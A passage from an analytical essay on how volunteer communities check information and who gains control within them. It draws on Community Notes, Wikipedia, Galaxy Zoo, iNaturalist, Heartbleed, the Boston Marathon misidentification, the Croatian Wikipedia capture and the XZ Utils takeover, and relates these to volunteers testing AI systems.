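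Many doubtful posts never get a visible note. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. Contributors had written notes on 15.6% of them, and X was displaying a note on 3.3%. The 3.3% figure understates coverage, because Grok judged about half of the posts it ruled on to be true, and X doesn't display notes that confirm a post. Among posts Grok judged false, 7.0% had a visible note. Grok is an imperfect judge, but an earlier test found that it agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each other.

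Contributors also seem to avoid difficult cases. The posts easiest to fact-check had a 9.3% chance of getting a note, compared with 5.0% for the hardest, according to *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026).

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, examined 437,396 notes and found that X displayed 10% of them and later withdrew 30.2% of those. Once a note became public, people who usually disagreed with its author gave it more negative ratings. Some of the withdrawn notes may have deserved to be withdrawn, but the pattern suggests that the first raters' agreement was often fragile.

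AI can now write plenty of notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had a language model write 1,614 notes on X over three months, and raters with different political views preferred them to human notes on the same posts. But people still have to rate the notes. Arora and colleagues report that between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of notes rose by 59% and ratings per note fell by 35%.

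### New names and fake accounts

A bad reputation doesn't deter people who can easily discard it. Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyse a community where anyone can return under a new name. If members treat newcomers well, a cheat can behave badly, change names and be treated well again. The community therefore has to make newcomers "pay their dues" by treating them poorly until they have a record.

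This is wasteful, because honest newcomers suffer for what cheats might do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do much better in their model, in which many players meet at random, stay for a limited time and occasionally make mistakes. If players never made mistakes, the community could deter cheats by having everyone stop cooperating after a single offence, but because they do, one slip would end all cooperation.

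The result applies only while names are easy to replace. Friedman and Resnick show how cryptography could give each person one free pseudonym that they cannot exchange for another. Ford and Strauss (2008) also argue that the trouble comes from disposable identities, not anonymous ones. They suggest "pseudonym parties", where each person who attends in person receives one online identity. A volunteer group could hold such parties to let testers stay anonymous, although people who live far away or fear being recognised might not come.

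One person can also run many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Prost cites a proof that, under realistic conditions, such attacks are always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities. Prost also cites a result showing that no reputation formula that treats all accounts alike can be completely safe from fake ones, though some formulas that treat them differently can be. A community could, for example, start from a few members it already trusts and give weight to the people they vouch for. This makes it safer but gives those first members more say than anyone else.

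Community Notes is harder to cheat than a simple vote, since a hundred fake accounts with the same viewpoint would add little to a note's score. But the accounts can pretend to disagree. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 fake accounts that each rated 100 existing notes to acquire a chosen position on the scale, and the accounts ended up spread across most of it. If such accounts then all support the same note, the software counts this as agreement between opposing sides. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-average scores could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten well-placed ratings each. The simulation covered only the core model, without X's other defences against coordinated voting. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes and have since added protections against the attack.

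### Reputation in the wrong subject

A good record in one subject may be weak evidence of good judgment in another. Community Notes' 2022 filter gave each rater one score for all topics, so a person with a good record on sports notes had the same standing on notes about vaccines. Stack Overflow belongs to a network of sites on different subjects, and an established member of one gets 100 points on joining another. This does little harm, since 100 points bring only basic privileges. Carrying reputation across subjects would matter more if it let a programmer who had found dozens of security flaws overrule a nurse about whether a chatbot's advice was dangerous.

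Keeping a separate reputation for each subject would avoid this, but each record would rest on less evidence and more people would count as newcomers. Separate reputations also wouldn't help against someone who does good work to gain trust and then abuses it, as happened with the XZ Utils back door.

### How AIDS activists won over researchers

Volunteers also need a reputation among professionals, who may never have seen their work. AIDS activists in the United States earned one in the late 1980s and early 1990s, though few of them had scientific training. They wanted changes to the clinical trials that tested new drugs, and by the time Epstein studied them for *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), they had full votes on the government committees that oversaw AIDS drug research.

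The activists began by learning the scientific vocabulary. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other activists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that Richman would have punished a medical student for it, but he said Harrington later became an important contributor. Once activists could discuss the science, researchers' own norms obliged them to consider the activists' arguments on their merits.

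Activists also persuaded researchers that they spoke for patients. This gave them bargaining power, because researchers needed patients who would enrol in trials and follow the rules. Demonstrations of more than 1,000 people at government health agencies helped too. Volunteers who test AI can learn the technical language, but they have less bargaining power because a company can test its model without them.

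The activists' best arguments were about both ethics and method. Early trials mostly enrolled middle-class white men. Activists said it was unfair to deny other patients a chance of treatment, and that results from such a narrow group might not apply to everyone who would take the drug. People who test chatbots in languages that a company has neglected can make a similar argument.

The activists also took sides in an existing scientific dispute. In 1983 the Yale professor Alvan Feinstein had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use very similar patients to get clean results, with "pragmatic" ones that resemble ordinary medical practice. Terry Sutton, an activist with a sight-threatening eye infection, could not join a trial because he had already taken another drug for it. Activists argued that strict rules like this led desperate patients to lie about their medication, which spoiled the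 data anyway. Because some doctors and statisticians already favoured pragmatic trials, the activists had allies with credentials. Researchers began to admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines during a trial.

As the leading AIDS activists succeeded, they became more distant from the people they spoke for. One former activist told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Most of the leaders were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and other activists resented their access to officials. As the leaders learned more, some came to favour the stricter trials they had once opposed, and critics within the movement said the prestige of science had seduced them.

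## How accurate is volunteer work, and which errors persist?

A community that judges its members by how often they agree with one another could be collectively wrong without noticing, so researchers have compared volunteers' work with the judgement of outside experts. Volunteers usually do well in these comparisons, sometimes better than a single professional. But the comparisons cover only what volunteers chose to record, and often only the part they agreed on.

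### Wikipedia and Britannica

The best-known comparison appeared in *Nature* in December 2005. Its reporters took articles on 50 scientific subjects from the websites of Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica and sent each pair to an expert, without saying which encyclopedia each article came from. From the 42 usable reviews, they counted 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors, such as misinterpreting an important concept.

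Britannica demanded a retraction, and its *Fatally Flawed* (2006) pointed out that *Nature* had described Wikipedia in its headline as coming "close" to Britannica, although Wikipedia had about a third more errors. One reviewer had seen only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and *Nature* had then counted points from the rest of the article as omissions. Other reviewers had read text from a yearbook or from an edition for younger readers, and one had read passages that *Nature*'s staff had combined from two articles. *Nature* also had not checked its reviewers' claims, including one that Britannica had misspelled the Italian town of Crotone, when it had used the standard spelling.

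In its reply, *Nature* (2006) admitted that it had not checked the reviewers' claims. But the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia they were reading, so their mistakes should have affected Wikipedia and Britannica equally. *Nature* had used excerpts from both, and Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

Blind reviewing is a good answer to the complaint about careless reviewers but a weaker one to the complaint about excerpts, because cutting an article creates omissions that weren't in the original, and longer articles lose more. If this affected Britannica more, the real gap was wider than the published one.

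The figure of four errors per article also depends on who was counting. When one encyclopedia had many errors on a subject, the other tended to as well, with a correlation of 0.574, according to *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*. Either some subjects are harder to write about or some reviewers were stricter. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that Wikipedia's science articles in 2005 had somewhat more errors than Britannica's and about as many grave ones. That conclusion doesn't extend to biographies, politics, or Wikipedia today.

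### Galaxies and wildebeest

Pictures are a cleaner test of accuracy than encyclopedia articles, because volunteers and experts can answer the same question about the same picture. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008) asked the public to sort 893,212 galaxies into six categories, such as elliptical or clockwise spiral. Anyone who got more than 11 of 15 practice galaxies right could join. More than 100,000 people took part, and each galaxy received about 38 classifications.

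In most cases, the volunteers' galaxy classifications agreed with three professional catalogues more than 90% of the time. One catalogue recorded which way some 2,500 spiral galaxies turned. The volunteers disagreed with it on ten, and a second look showed that the professional astronomer had been wrong about all ten. A later round asked about finer details, such as how tightly a galaxy's arms are wound. Willett, Lintott and Bamford (2013), in *Galaxy Zoo 2*, again found at least 90% agreement with professionals.

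Most of the 2008 comparisons used only galaxies on which at least 80% of the votes agreed, about a third of the total, so they provide much less evidence about the galaxies that people found confusing.

Snapshot Serengeti had no entry test. Automatic cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park had taken more than a million pictures of passing animals, and over 28,000 volunteers named the species they saw, choosing from 48 possibilities. About 27 people looked at each image, and the most popular answer won. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016), in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, checked the winners against a random sample of 3,829 images that experts had identified:

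| | Correct |
|---|---|
| One volunteer | about 85% |
| Five volunteers combined | about 90% |
| Ten volunteers combined | about 95% |
| One expert | 96.6% |
| All volunteers combined | 97.9% |

The last figure may be slightly too high. Two of the researchers decided the answers for the difficult images and for those on which an expert had disagreed with the volunteers. If an expert and the volunteers had made the same mistake on an image that looked easy, the mistake would have stayed in the answer key and counted as correct. On the other hand, more than a third of the volunteers' errors came from 29 images that the experts could not identify, and the website had no button for "impossible".

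Accuracy also differs greatly between species. Volunteers were right about every giraffe and hippopotamus, but only 70% of the animals they called jackals and 50% of those they called aardwolves were identified correctly. Results also vary between projects. The same voting method was 93.5% accurate for AmazonCam Tambopata, a similar project in the Peruvian rainforest, according to *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches*.

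Margaret Kosmala, one of the Serengeti researchers, and three colleagues reviewed the wider literature on ecological projects in 2016. They concluded that volunteers can match or surpass professionals in well-designed projects, and advised scientists to judge each dataset by its collection methods and intended use rather than distrust it because volunteers collected it.

### Why combining answers helps

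Suppose nine people answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that exactly five of them are right is 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or 17.2%, since there are 126 ways to choose five people out of nine. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine gives the chance that the majority is right:

17.2% + 26.7% + 26.7% + 15.6% + 4.0% ≈ 90%

The group is more accurate than its individual members because they usually make different mistakes, and the majority is wrong only when at least five of them are wrong at once.

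Now suppose that in 30% of cases all nine share one judgement, perhaps because they learned from the same field guide. In those cases the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than one person. Overall, the majority is right in 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 90% of cases, or about 84%. Recruiting more people helps only in the cases where they judge independently, so even an unlimited number of judges cannot raise accuracy above 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 100%, or 91%.

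| Judges | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, 30% shared judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 84% |
| 25 | 98% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 91% |

Majority voting lowers accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. If each of nine independent judges is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time.

The Serengeti volunteers' mistakes were correlated. If people who are right 85% of the time made independent mistakes, five of them together would reach about 97% accuracy and ten would pass 99%, but the actual figures were 90% and 95%. Some images are hard for everybody, so volunteers repeat the same wrong answer, usually an animal of similar size, shape and colour. Accuracy stayed low for civets, genets and striped hyenas, which are all rare, even with 30 volunteers.

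Disagreement among volunteers is at least a useful warning. Swanson and colleagues scored it with a formula called evenness:

evenness = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … ) / ln S

Here S is the number of different species that volunteers named, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the votes that each received. The score is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.47 if nine people say wildebeest and one says buffalo, and 1 if the votes split evenly. When the score was below 0.5, the answer with the most votes was right 99.8% of the time. Above 0.5 it was right 85% of the time, and above 0.75 only 71%. A project can therefore reserve its experts for the images that volunteers disagree about. A group testing chatbots could do the same with reports of harmful answers, though it would miss any error that all its members shared.

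Galaxy Zoo volunteers shared an error that was nearly mistaken for a discovery. Among spirals with at least 80% agreement, volunteers classified 17,100 as clockwise and 18,471 as anticlockwise. A gap that large is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. If it was real, it suggested that the universe has a preferred direction, contrary to what cosmologists assume.

Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, a companion to the first paper, suspected the volunteers instead. They put mirror images of 91,303 of the galaxies on the website, along with black-and-white copies for comparison. Mirroring reverses every spiral, so a real excess of anticlockwise galaxies should have become an excess of clockwise ones. Volunteers still saw more anticlockwise galaxies. In a random sample, Land and colleagues then counted only the galaxies that passed the 80% test in both the original and mirrored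 images, and found 739 of each kind.

People may find anticlockwise spirals easier to see, or the button layout may have influenced them. More votes would not have corrected the bias, since nearly everyone leaned the same way. *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding* (2016) found that the excess of anticlockwise spirals shrank as agreement rose but persisted even for galaxies on which all volunteers agreed.

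Clockwise spirals were probably a little less likely than anticlockwise ones to reach 80% agreement, so more of them dropped out of the catalogue. That would make the proportions wrong even if every label were right. Land and colleagues did not think volunteers had mislabelled the galaxies they agreed about.

### Two people and a photograph

iNaturalist, the wildlife-recording site, gives most sightings far fewer than 38 votes. A record becomes "Research Grade" when at least two people have identified it and more than two-thirds of them agree on the species. In spring 2024 iNaturalist (2024) took a random sample of 10,000 records and asked more than 2,750 experienced users to check them. It estimated that 95% of Research Grade records were correct. An earlier iNaturalist test with 1,000 records had put the figure at 97%, against 79% for records still waiting for enough people to agree, and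 iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) again reported 95%.

The checkers could see the existing identifications, which may have swayed them. In the second test, a user needed only three earlier identifications of the same kind of organism on the same continent to qualify as a checker. Still, outsiders have found similar accuracy. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* reports that fifty experts examined plant records from three national parks in the state and found that 97% of the Research Grade ones were right.

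Common, easily recognised species such as mallards and monarch butterflies raise these averages considerably. For common European fungi, iNaturalist estimated accuracy at 81%. *Community Science*, a study of small mammals, found hardly any errors for distinctive species but an error rate of about 20% for northern flying squirrels, which look very similar to southern ones.

Professionals misidentify plants too. In *Quantifying error in occurrence data*, White, Soltis and colleagues (2023) compared Research Grade records from iNaturalist with images of pressed plants from botanical collections, using 500 of each for each of ten plant families in the south-eastern United States. They judged 84% of the iNaturalist records correct and 1.3% wrong, compared with 76% and 3.3% for the collections, although they had expected iNaturalist to do worse. Some of the collections' other labels used outdated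 names. The comparison slightly favours iNaturalist, because its records often have several photographs and most pressed plants have only one. Botanists who doubt the label on a pressed plant can also re-examine the plant itself.

White and colleagues could not judge about 14% of each set from the images. This share can be much larger. *Citizen science data as a tool for monitoring moss diversity in Poland* describes a check of 1,654 volunteer records, in which three (0.2%) were clearly wrong and 70.4% clearly matched their photographs. The remaining 29.4% were of mosses that nobody can confirm without a microscope. Anyone quoting the accuracy of volunteers should therefore say how the unsettled cases were counted.

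Because so few people check each record, a shared mistake is especially dangerous. iNaturalist's software suggests a name for each photograph. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* reports that the software typically suggests European or North American species even for snails photographed in Brazil, and that users then confirm the wrong name. If one person accepts the suggestion and another agrees because it looks plausible, the record has two votes, but both depend on the software's judgement.

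iNaturalist's tests have led to at least one repair. The first turned up records whose photographs showed several unrelated organisms, a problem that the site estimated affected some 350,000 records. It added a way for users to flag them.

Official records can also be a poor standard for judging volunteers. *The Data are Clear*, from the human rights research group HRDAG, describes a project in which hundreds of volunteers read complaints against the Chicago police. The department's published summaries often understated the seriousness of the complaints. For example, incidents that volunteers classed as sexual assault could appear as improper searches. HRDAG gives no measure of the volunteers' accuracy, but scoring them against the police summaries would have marked them wrong for noticing what the summaries left out.

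### What nobody records

Most of the figures above measure accuracy, the share of recorded claims that are right, rather than completeness, the share of what is there that somebody has recorded. If a birdwatcher lists ten of the thirty species in a wood and names them all correctly, the list is fully accurate but one-third complete.

Completeness is harder to measure, because it requires an independent estimate of what there was to find. *The City Nature Challenge as an urban BioBlitz* compared two short volunteer events in Berlin with an international database that listed 2,440 species for the city between 2016 and 2022. The volunteers found 1,027 of them, or 42%. That is a lot for two short events, but the database itself includes only species that someone noticed and reported.

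Volunteers' records have predictable gaps in the places and organisms they cover. *Online Crowdsourced Data from iNaturalist Can Assist Monitoring of Invasive Mosquitoes* found more mosquito records in populous and more developed countries, so an invasive species is more likely to go unnoticed elsewhere. *How Do Young Community and Citizen Science Volunteers Support Scientific Research* reports that plants made up 42% of iNaturalist's records in October 2020 and protozoans 0.1%. Even when people photograph an obscure organism, there may be nobody to identify it. *Integrating images, sounds, citizen science and AI to assess the biodiversity*, a study of Brazil's Atlantic Forest, found that 98% of bird records had been identified to species level, compared with 40% of insect records and 20% of fungus records.

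AI systems trained on these records have the same gaps. *Is conservation AI ready?* tested automatic identification of Colombian animals and found that it worked well only for species with hundreds or thousands of public photographs. For species with some of the fewest photographs, estimated accuracy was 41% for mammals and about 6% for amphibians. If volunteers then rely on the software to identify what they find, the least-known species will remain poorly known.

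Wikipedia's coverage of people has a similar problem. In 2014, only about 15% of biographies on English Wikipedia were of women. In May 2018, a volunteer reviewer rejected a draft article about the physicist Donna Strickland because its sources did not show that she was notable. She won a Nobel Prize that October. The reviewer had applied the rules much as intended, but the rules require published sources, and journalists and academics had written less about women.

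All these cases fail one of the four conditions for easy checking, which is that there must be something to inspect. Even if the other three hold, no filter or committee can query a record that nobody submitted. Communities have had to look for what is missing. Women in Red, a Wikipedia project founded in 2015, lists women who have no article and helps editors write about them, and the share of biographies that are about women has since risen to about 20%. eBird asks observers whether they are reporting every species they could identify, and how long they spent looking. If they reported them all, a species missing from the list suggests that the bird was absent or hard to find, and researchers can estimate which.

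Volunteers who test AI will have the same problem. A thousand accurate reports about a chatbot's answers in English would reveal very little about its answers in Swahili. They would not even show how often its English answers are bad unless the testers also recorded the good ones.

### Invented Russian history

Between about 2012 and 2022, a Chinese Wikipedia editor under the name Zhemao wrote more than 200 articles on medieval Russia, full of invented battles and rulers. They also described an invented great silver mine at Kashin. Zhemao claimed to have a doctorate in Russian history and gave long lists of references, and other editors admired the articles. In June 2022 Yifan, a Chinese novelist researching the silver mine, tried to trace the sources and found that some did not exist and others did not mention the events. Zhemao then apologised and admitted to being a housewife who had no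 university degree and could not read Russian. The inventions had begun as guesses to fill gaps in machine translations.

Checking Zhemao's articles took far more work than writing them, although checking is supposed to take less. Zhemao could invent a reference in a minute, but an editor checking it had to read Russian and find an obscure book. The articles also referred to one another, so a reader who looked up one false event would find others that seemed to confirm it. Zhemao's claimed doctorate also gave people a reason not to check. On the Croatian edition, some false history lasted because administrators protected it, but the Chinese editors had not noticed the false articles.

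Chinese Wikipedia editors blocked Zhemao's accounts, deleted most of the articles and reviewed the rest. This repaired the damage, but Russian sources remained as hard for Chinese readers to check as before.

Such long-lived hoaxes are unusual. In a 2016 study of hoax articles on the English Wikipedia, the computer scientists Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec found that patrollers had flagged about 90% of them within an hour, while about 1% lasted more than a year. Those figures include only hoaxes that somebody eventually caught. When the researchers showed people a hoax next to a genuine article, the participants identified the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Well-written hoaxes on obscure subjects probably escape detection more often than these figures suggest, much as the imaginary sightings of common birds did on eBird.

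### Code that everyone used and few people read

Programmers like to say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people can read a piece of code, someone will quickly spot any fault in it. OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. At the end of 2011, it accepted a new feature from Robin Seggelmann, a German doctoral student. One of the project's few developers reviewed the code, but neither Seggelmann nor the reviewer noticed a serious mistake in it.

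A feature of OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected. The first computer sent a short message, stated its length and asked for it back. OpenSSL never checked the stated length. An attacker could send a single character, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive that character followed by whatever came next in the other computer's memory. This could include passwords, or the secret key that protected the whole site. Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon discovered the flaw independently, and it became public in April 2014 under the name Heartbleed. It had been in released versions for two years, and by one estimate about half a million secure websites were vulnerable.

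All four conditions for easy checking were met. Anyone could read the code, the mistake was easy to recognise once seen, programmers agreed that it was a mistake, and the project's history recorded who had written and approved it. But someone still had to look for it, and Benkler's volunteers choose their own tasks. Few people choose to reread another programmer's encryption code. Some of the world's richest companies depended on OpenSSL, and each could assume that someone else had checked it, but the project had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

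The remedy was mostly paid and compulsory work. The Linux Foundation persuaded large technology companies to contribute to a fund for neglected software, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. OpenSSL also recruited more people and required a second team member to review every change. Other programmers made their own versions of the code and removed large parts they thought nobody needed.

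The backlog on iNaturalist is a milder case of the same shortage. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a 2026 discussion on the site's forum, one user complained that records awaiting identification were piling up much faster than new specialists arrived. Volunteers testing an AI system would probably also focus on the exciting faults. A group that wanted the dull parts examined would have to assign someone to them, and possibly pay that person.

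### The wrong man

In April 2013 two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people. Users of Reddit, a discussion site where votes decide which posts are most prominent, opened a forum to search photographs of the crowd for suspicious people with bags. On 18 April the FBI published pictures of two suspects. The *Washington Post* later reported that it did so partly to protect people whom internet users and the press were wrongly accusing.

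Some users thought one suspect looked like Sunil Tripathi, a student at Brown University who had been missing for a month. That night a false rumour spread on Twitter that the police had named him over their radio, and several journalists repeated it. His family had been using a Facebook page to look for him, and took it down after strangers filled it with abuse. By morning the police had identified the bombers as two brothers, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Tripathi had probably been dead for weeks when members of Brown's rowing team spotted his body in the water in Providence a few days later.

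Reddit's users had plenty to inspect but no shared standard of evidence. Birdwatchers know which features separate two similar species and expect an observer to describe them. The forum's users hadn't agreed on how closely a face must match a blurred photograph, or what else an accusation would need. The thousands of people who repeated the name weren't independent judges because they had seen one another's posts and votes, so their agreement added almost nothing to the first person's guess. Readers could see the accusation at once, but the police held the evidence that would have refuted it.

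Wikipedia can usually publish first and check later because a revert undoes most of the harm of a wrong date, but a revert would not have undone the harm to the Tripathis. Reddit's existing rule against posting personal information had not prevented that harm. Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, apologised for the "online witch hunts", and the forum closed. After a gunman attacked the Washington Navy Yard that September, someone opened a similar forum, and Reddit quickly shut it down.

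## Who gains control when there are few formal rules?

Reddit could close the second forum because it owned the website. Many volunteer groups have no owner who will step in, so their members have to deal with trouble themselves. Some members inevitably have more influence than others over how this is done, and the rest may be unable to stop them if they abuse that influence.

### Freeman's argument

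In the early 1970s, much of the American women's liberation movement consisted of small discussion groups that rejected leaders and formal rules. Freeman (1972) objected in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that no group can be without a structure. People differ in talent, temperament and background, so any group that meets for long enough settles into a pattern in which some members have more influence. Refusing to create official positions doesn't prevent this, because the unofficial ones remain.

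The influential members are usually a set of friends. They talk between meetings, listen to each other more than to anyone else, and know whose approval a decision needs. Freeman stressed that this isn't a conspiracy, since they would probably be friends anyway. Competence hardly matters for getting into the circle. New members need to fit in and have time to spare, so someone with a full-time job may never get in.

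Because the group never gave these people their power, it has no way to take it back. They may well behave responsibly, but nobody can make them. Freeman thought written rules would let everyone else see how the group makes decisions and give them a way to challenge the people who make them, though she did not expect rules to abolish such circles.

Freeman also described two dangers from outside. Journalists want someone to quote, so they choose a spokesperson themselves, and the movement cannot dismiss a person it never appointed. An organised political faction can also easily take over a group that has neither formal rules nor a strong circle of friends already in charge.

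Freeman accepted that a group without formal structure occasionally works well. It needs a narrow task, members with similar backgrounds, constant communication, and at least two people with each skill the task requires. Freeman thought these conditions limited such groups to about five people, or 10 to 15 if they split into overlapping teams.

In *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), published in the journal *Black Rose*, Cathy Levine replied that leaderless groups were a deliberate strategy that Freeman had misrepresented. She called Freeman's essay destructive, though written in good faith. Freeman had argued from her experience of the movement and did not systematically compare formal and informal groups. Her claim that every group has a structure is also nearly true by definition, since almost any pattern of influence would count as one. Her claim that informal leaders escape control is easier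 to test.

### Hundreds of wikis

Early in the twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which says that as an organisation grows, a few early members take lasting control and begin to put their own interests before everyone else's. Michels had studied political parties, which have plenty of written rules, so if the law holds, rules alone are not enough to prevent this.

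Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, tested the law on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia. Volunteers write these websites together, as they do Wikipedia. The records covered every edit from 2004 to April 2010. Shaw and Hill focused on administrators, who hold formal authority on each site.

Wikis with more contributors were less likely to appoint new administrators. Shaw and Hill's estimate implies 38% lower odds of adding one for a tenfold increase in registered contributors. As wikis grew, existing administrators also did more of the administrative work and reverted more edits by experienced contributors. The direction of these results is more credible than the size of the last two effects, which is hard to believe. A 1% rise in accounts went with a 3% rise in administrators' activity and a 5% rise in such reverts, so each doubling of a wiki's size would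 multiply them roughly eightfold and thirtyfold.

There are innocent explanations too. A wiki with enough administrators has no reason to appoint more, and a larger wiki may have more quarrels. Some of the wikis also stayed more democratic than others, and Shaw and Hill could not say why. Testing whether rules make a difference requires comparing communities that are alike in most other ways.

### The capture of the Croatian Wikipedia

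Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian speakers can understand one another, but each language has its own Wikipedia, and a fourth edition covers all of them as Serbo-Croatian. All four editions use the same software and basic principles. Only the Croatian one came under a faction's complete control, from about 2011 to 2020. To find out why, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, most of them Croatian or Serbian editors or volunteers who work across many editions.

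The founders of Croatian Wikipedia became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time, one of them was practically the only active editor who could appoint other administrators. Another attracted a personal following and later moved discussions to private chats on Discord and Telegram. This administrator installed friends as administrators and two more as "checkusers", who can see the internet addresses behind accounts and use them to catch people who run several. The group used fake accounts to rig elections, and one of its checkusers eventually fabricated data to help defend it.

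The faction applied Wikipedia's rules mainly to its critics. An administrator blocked one editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a policy against hate speech. Administrators repeatedly deleted another editor's work on LGBT subjects for small faults in language or style. Meanwhile, the article on Jasenovac, a concentration and extermination camp run by Croatia's fascist government during the Second World War, called it a collection and labour camp. The article gave equal weight to Holocaust deniers' and historians' estimates of the number of victims.

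Editors complained about this in public, and in 2018 the news site Balkan Insight reported on the Jasenovac article. By 2020 volunteers had removed many of the administrators from their posts and banned the worst offenders from Wikipedia.

Kharazian and colleagues' first explanation is that some editions were more tempting targets than others. The Croatian and Serbian editions each reached about four million devices a month, and their readers and editors cared about national history. The Bosnian edition reached about one million. The Serbo-Croatian edition reached two million but mostly attracted editors tired of nationalist disputes.

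The Serbian edition was as tempting a target as the Croatian one, but its editors had gained power much more easily. According to one of its founders, anyone who edited for a month became an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two could appoint others, so no small circle controlled appointments. One editor described the Serbian community as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers, so neither side could act unopposed. Freeman thought this kind of rivalry was often healthy, provided there were formal positions to compete for.

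The Serbian edition's rules also let editors vote to remove an administrator. Only editors with an account at least three months old and enough recent edits could vote, which made it harder to rig the result with fake accounts. The Croatian edition's page about administrators still had no removal procedure in June 2021. Serbia also had an active local Wikimedia charity, which drew outside attention to how editors ran the site, though it did not control the articles.

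The Croatian Wikipedia therefore differed from the groups Freeman described because it had official positions with considerable powers. But it had no effective local rules to restrain the people who held them. This was arguably worse than having no positions at all, since a circle of friends without the power to block people could only have ignored its critics.

Two editions are too few to show which difference mattered most. Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian 4.9 million, so the Serbian edition could draw on more editors. A community in which neither side dominates may also find it easier to agree on fair rules, so the rules may have partly resulted from the balance. Most interviewees saw the capture as a threat, and two administrators said to have played key roles in it did not reply. Still, editors of the Azerbaijani Wikipedia have complained of very similar abuses,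 including fake accounts and decisions made in private chats.

### A tired maintainer

The project behind XZ Utils, the compression tool in which Andres Freund found a back door in March 2024, had hardly any formal structure. Its founder, Lasse Collin, maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs from public emails how Collin came to share control with the attacker.

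Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first small improvement in October 2021. More followed, and they still look harmless. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of the changes. A "Dennis Ens" then asked whether anyone was still maintaining one version of the program. Collin apologised and said Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

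The complaints got harsher. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin explained that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens sympathized, added that "the community desires more", and suggested handing over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of these email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. The attacker had probably invented the impatient users. Collin couldn't tell whether they spoke for anyone, because the project had no membership list or votes, only a mailing list that anyone could write to.

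By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could put changes straight into the program, and The Intercept (2024) reported that nobody else had to approve them. Jia Tan published a new version in March 2023, arranged to receive reports from an automated testing service, and in January 2024 took control of the project's web page. The back door followed in February, almost 28 months after the first contribution. Two weeks after Freund's discovery, the attacker's identity was still unknown, and Fortune (2024) wrote that a government was probably responsible.

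This fits Freeman's account in that power changed hands through a private relationship, with no procedure that others could watch. But a formal vote might not have stopped Jia Tan, who had done more than a year of useful work and would have been a strong candidate. A rule requiring a second person to review every change would have been more useful, though the project would have needed a second person other than the attacker. The Serbian Wikipedia also gave newcomers power quickly, but to many of them, who could watch and overrule one another.

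The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reported a similar attempt in April 2024. Several similarly worded emails urged it to make their author a maintainer of a popular project, supposedly to fix urgent security problems that they did not specify. The foundation gave the senders no access. Ginn and Arasaratnam, in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, mention that the project had written security policies. The refusal is weak evidence that such policies work, because the senders had done little for the project and were much less patient than Jia Tan. Ginn and Arasaratnam advise projects to review maintainers' own changes and to check periodically who their maintainers are.

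Attackers have continued to target the people who run open-source projects. *Идеальный open-source* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Arch Linux had urgently switched off a popular feature after attackers took over abandoned software and added malicious code. In September 2026, *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls* (Kovacs, 2026) described attackers using fake video calls against people who maintain software written in Rust.

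### Can informal order last?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. Many economists had expected such people to ruin what they shared unless a government or private owner took charge. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had looked after shared resources for generations, sometimes for centuries. The successful ones tended to meet eight conditions:

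- It is clear who belongs to the group and what they share.
- The rules suit local circumstances.
- Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
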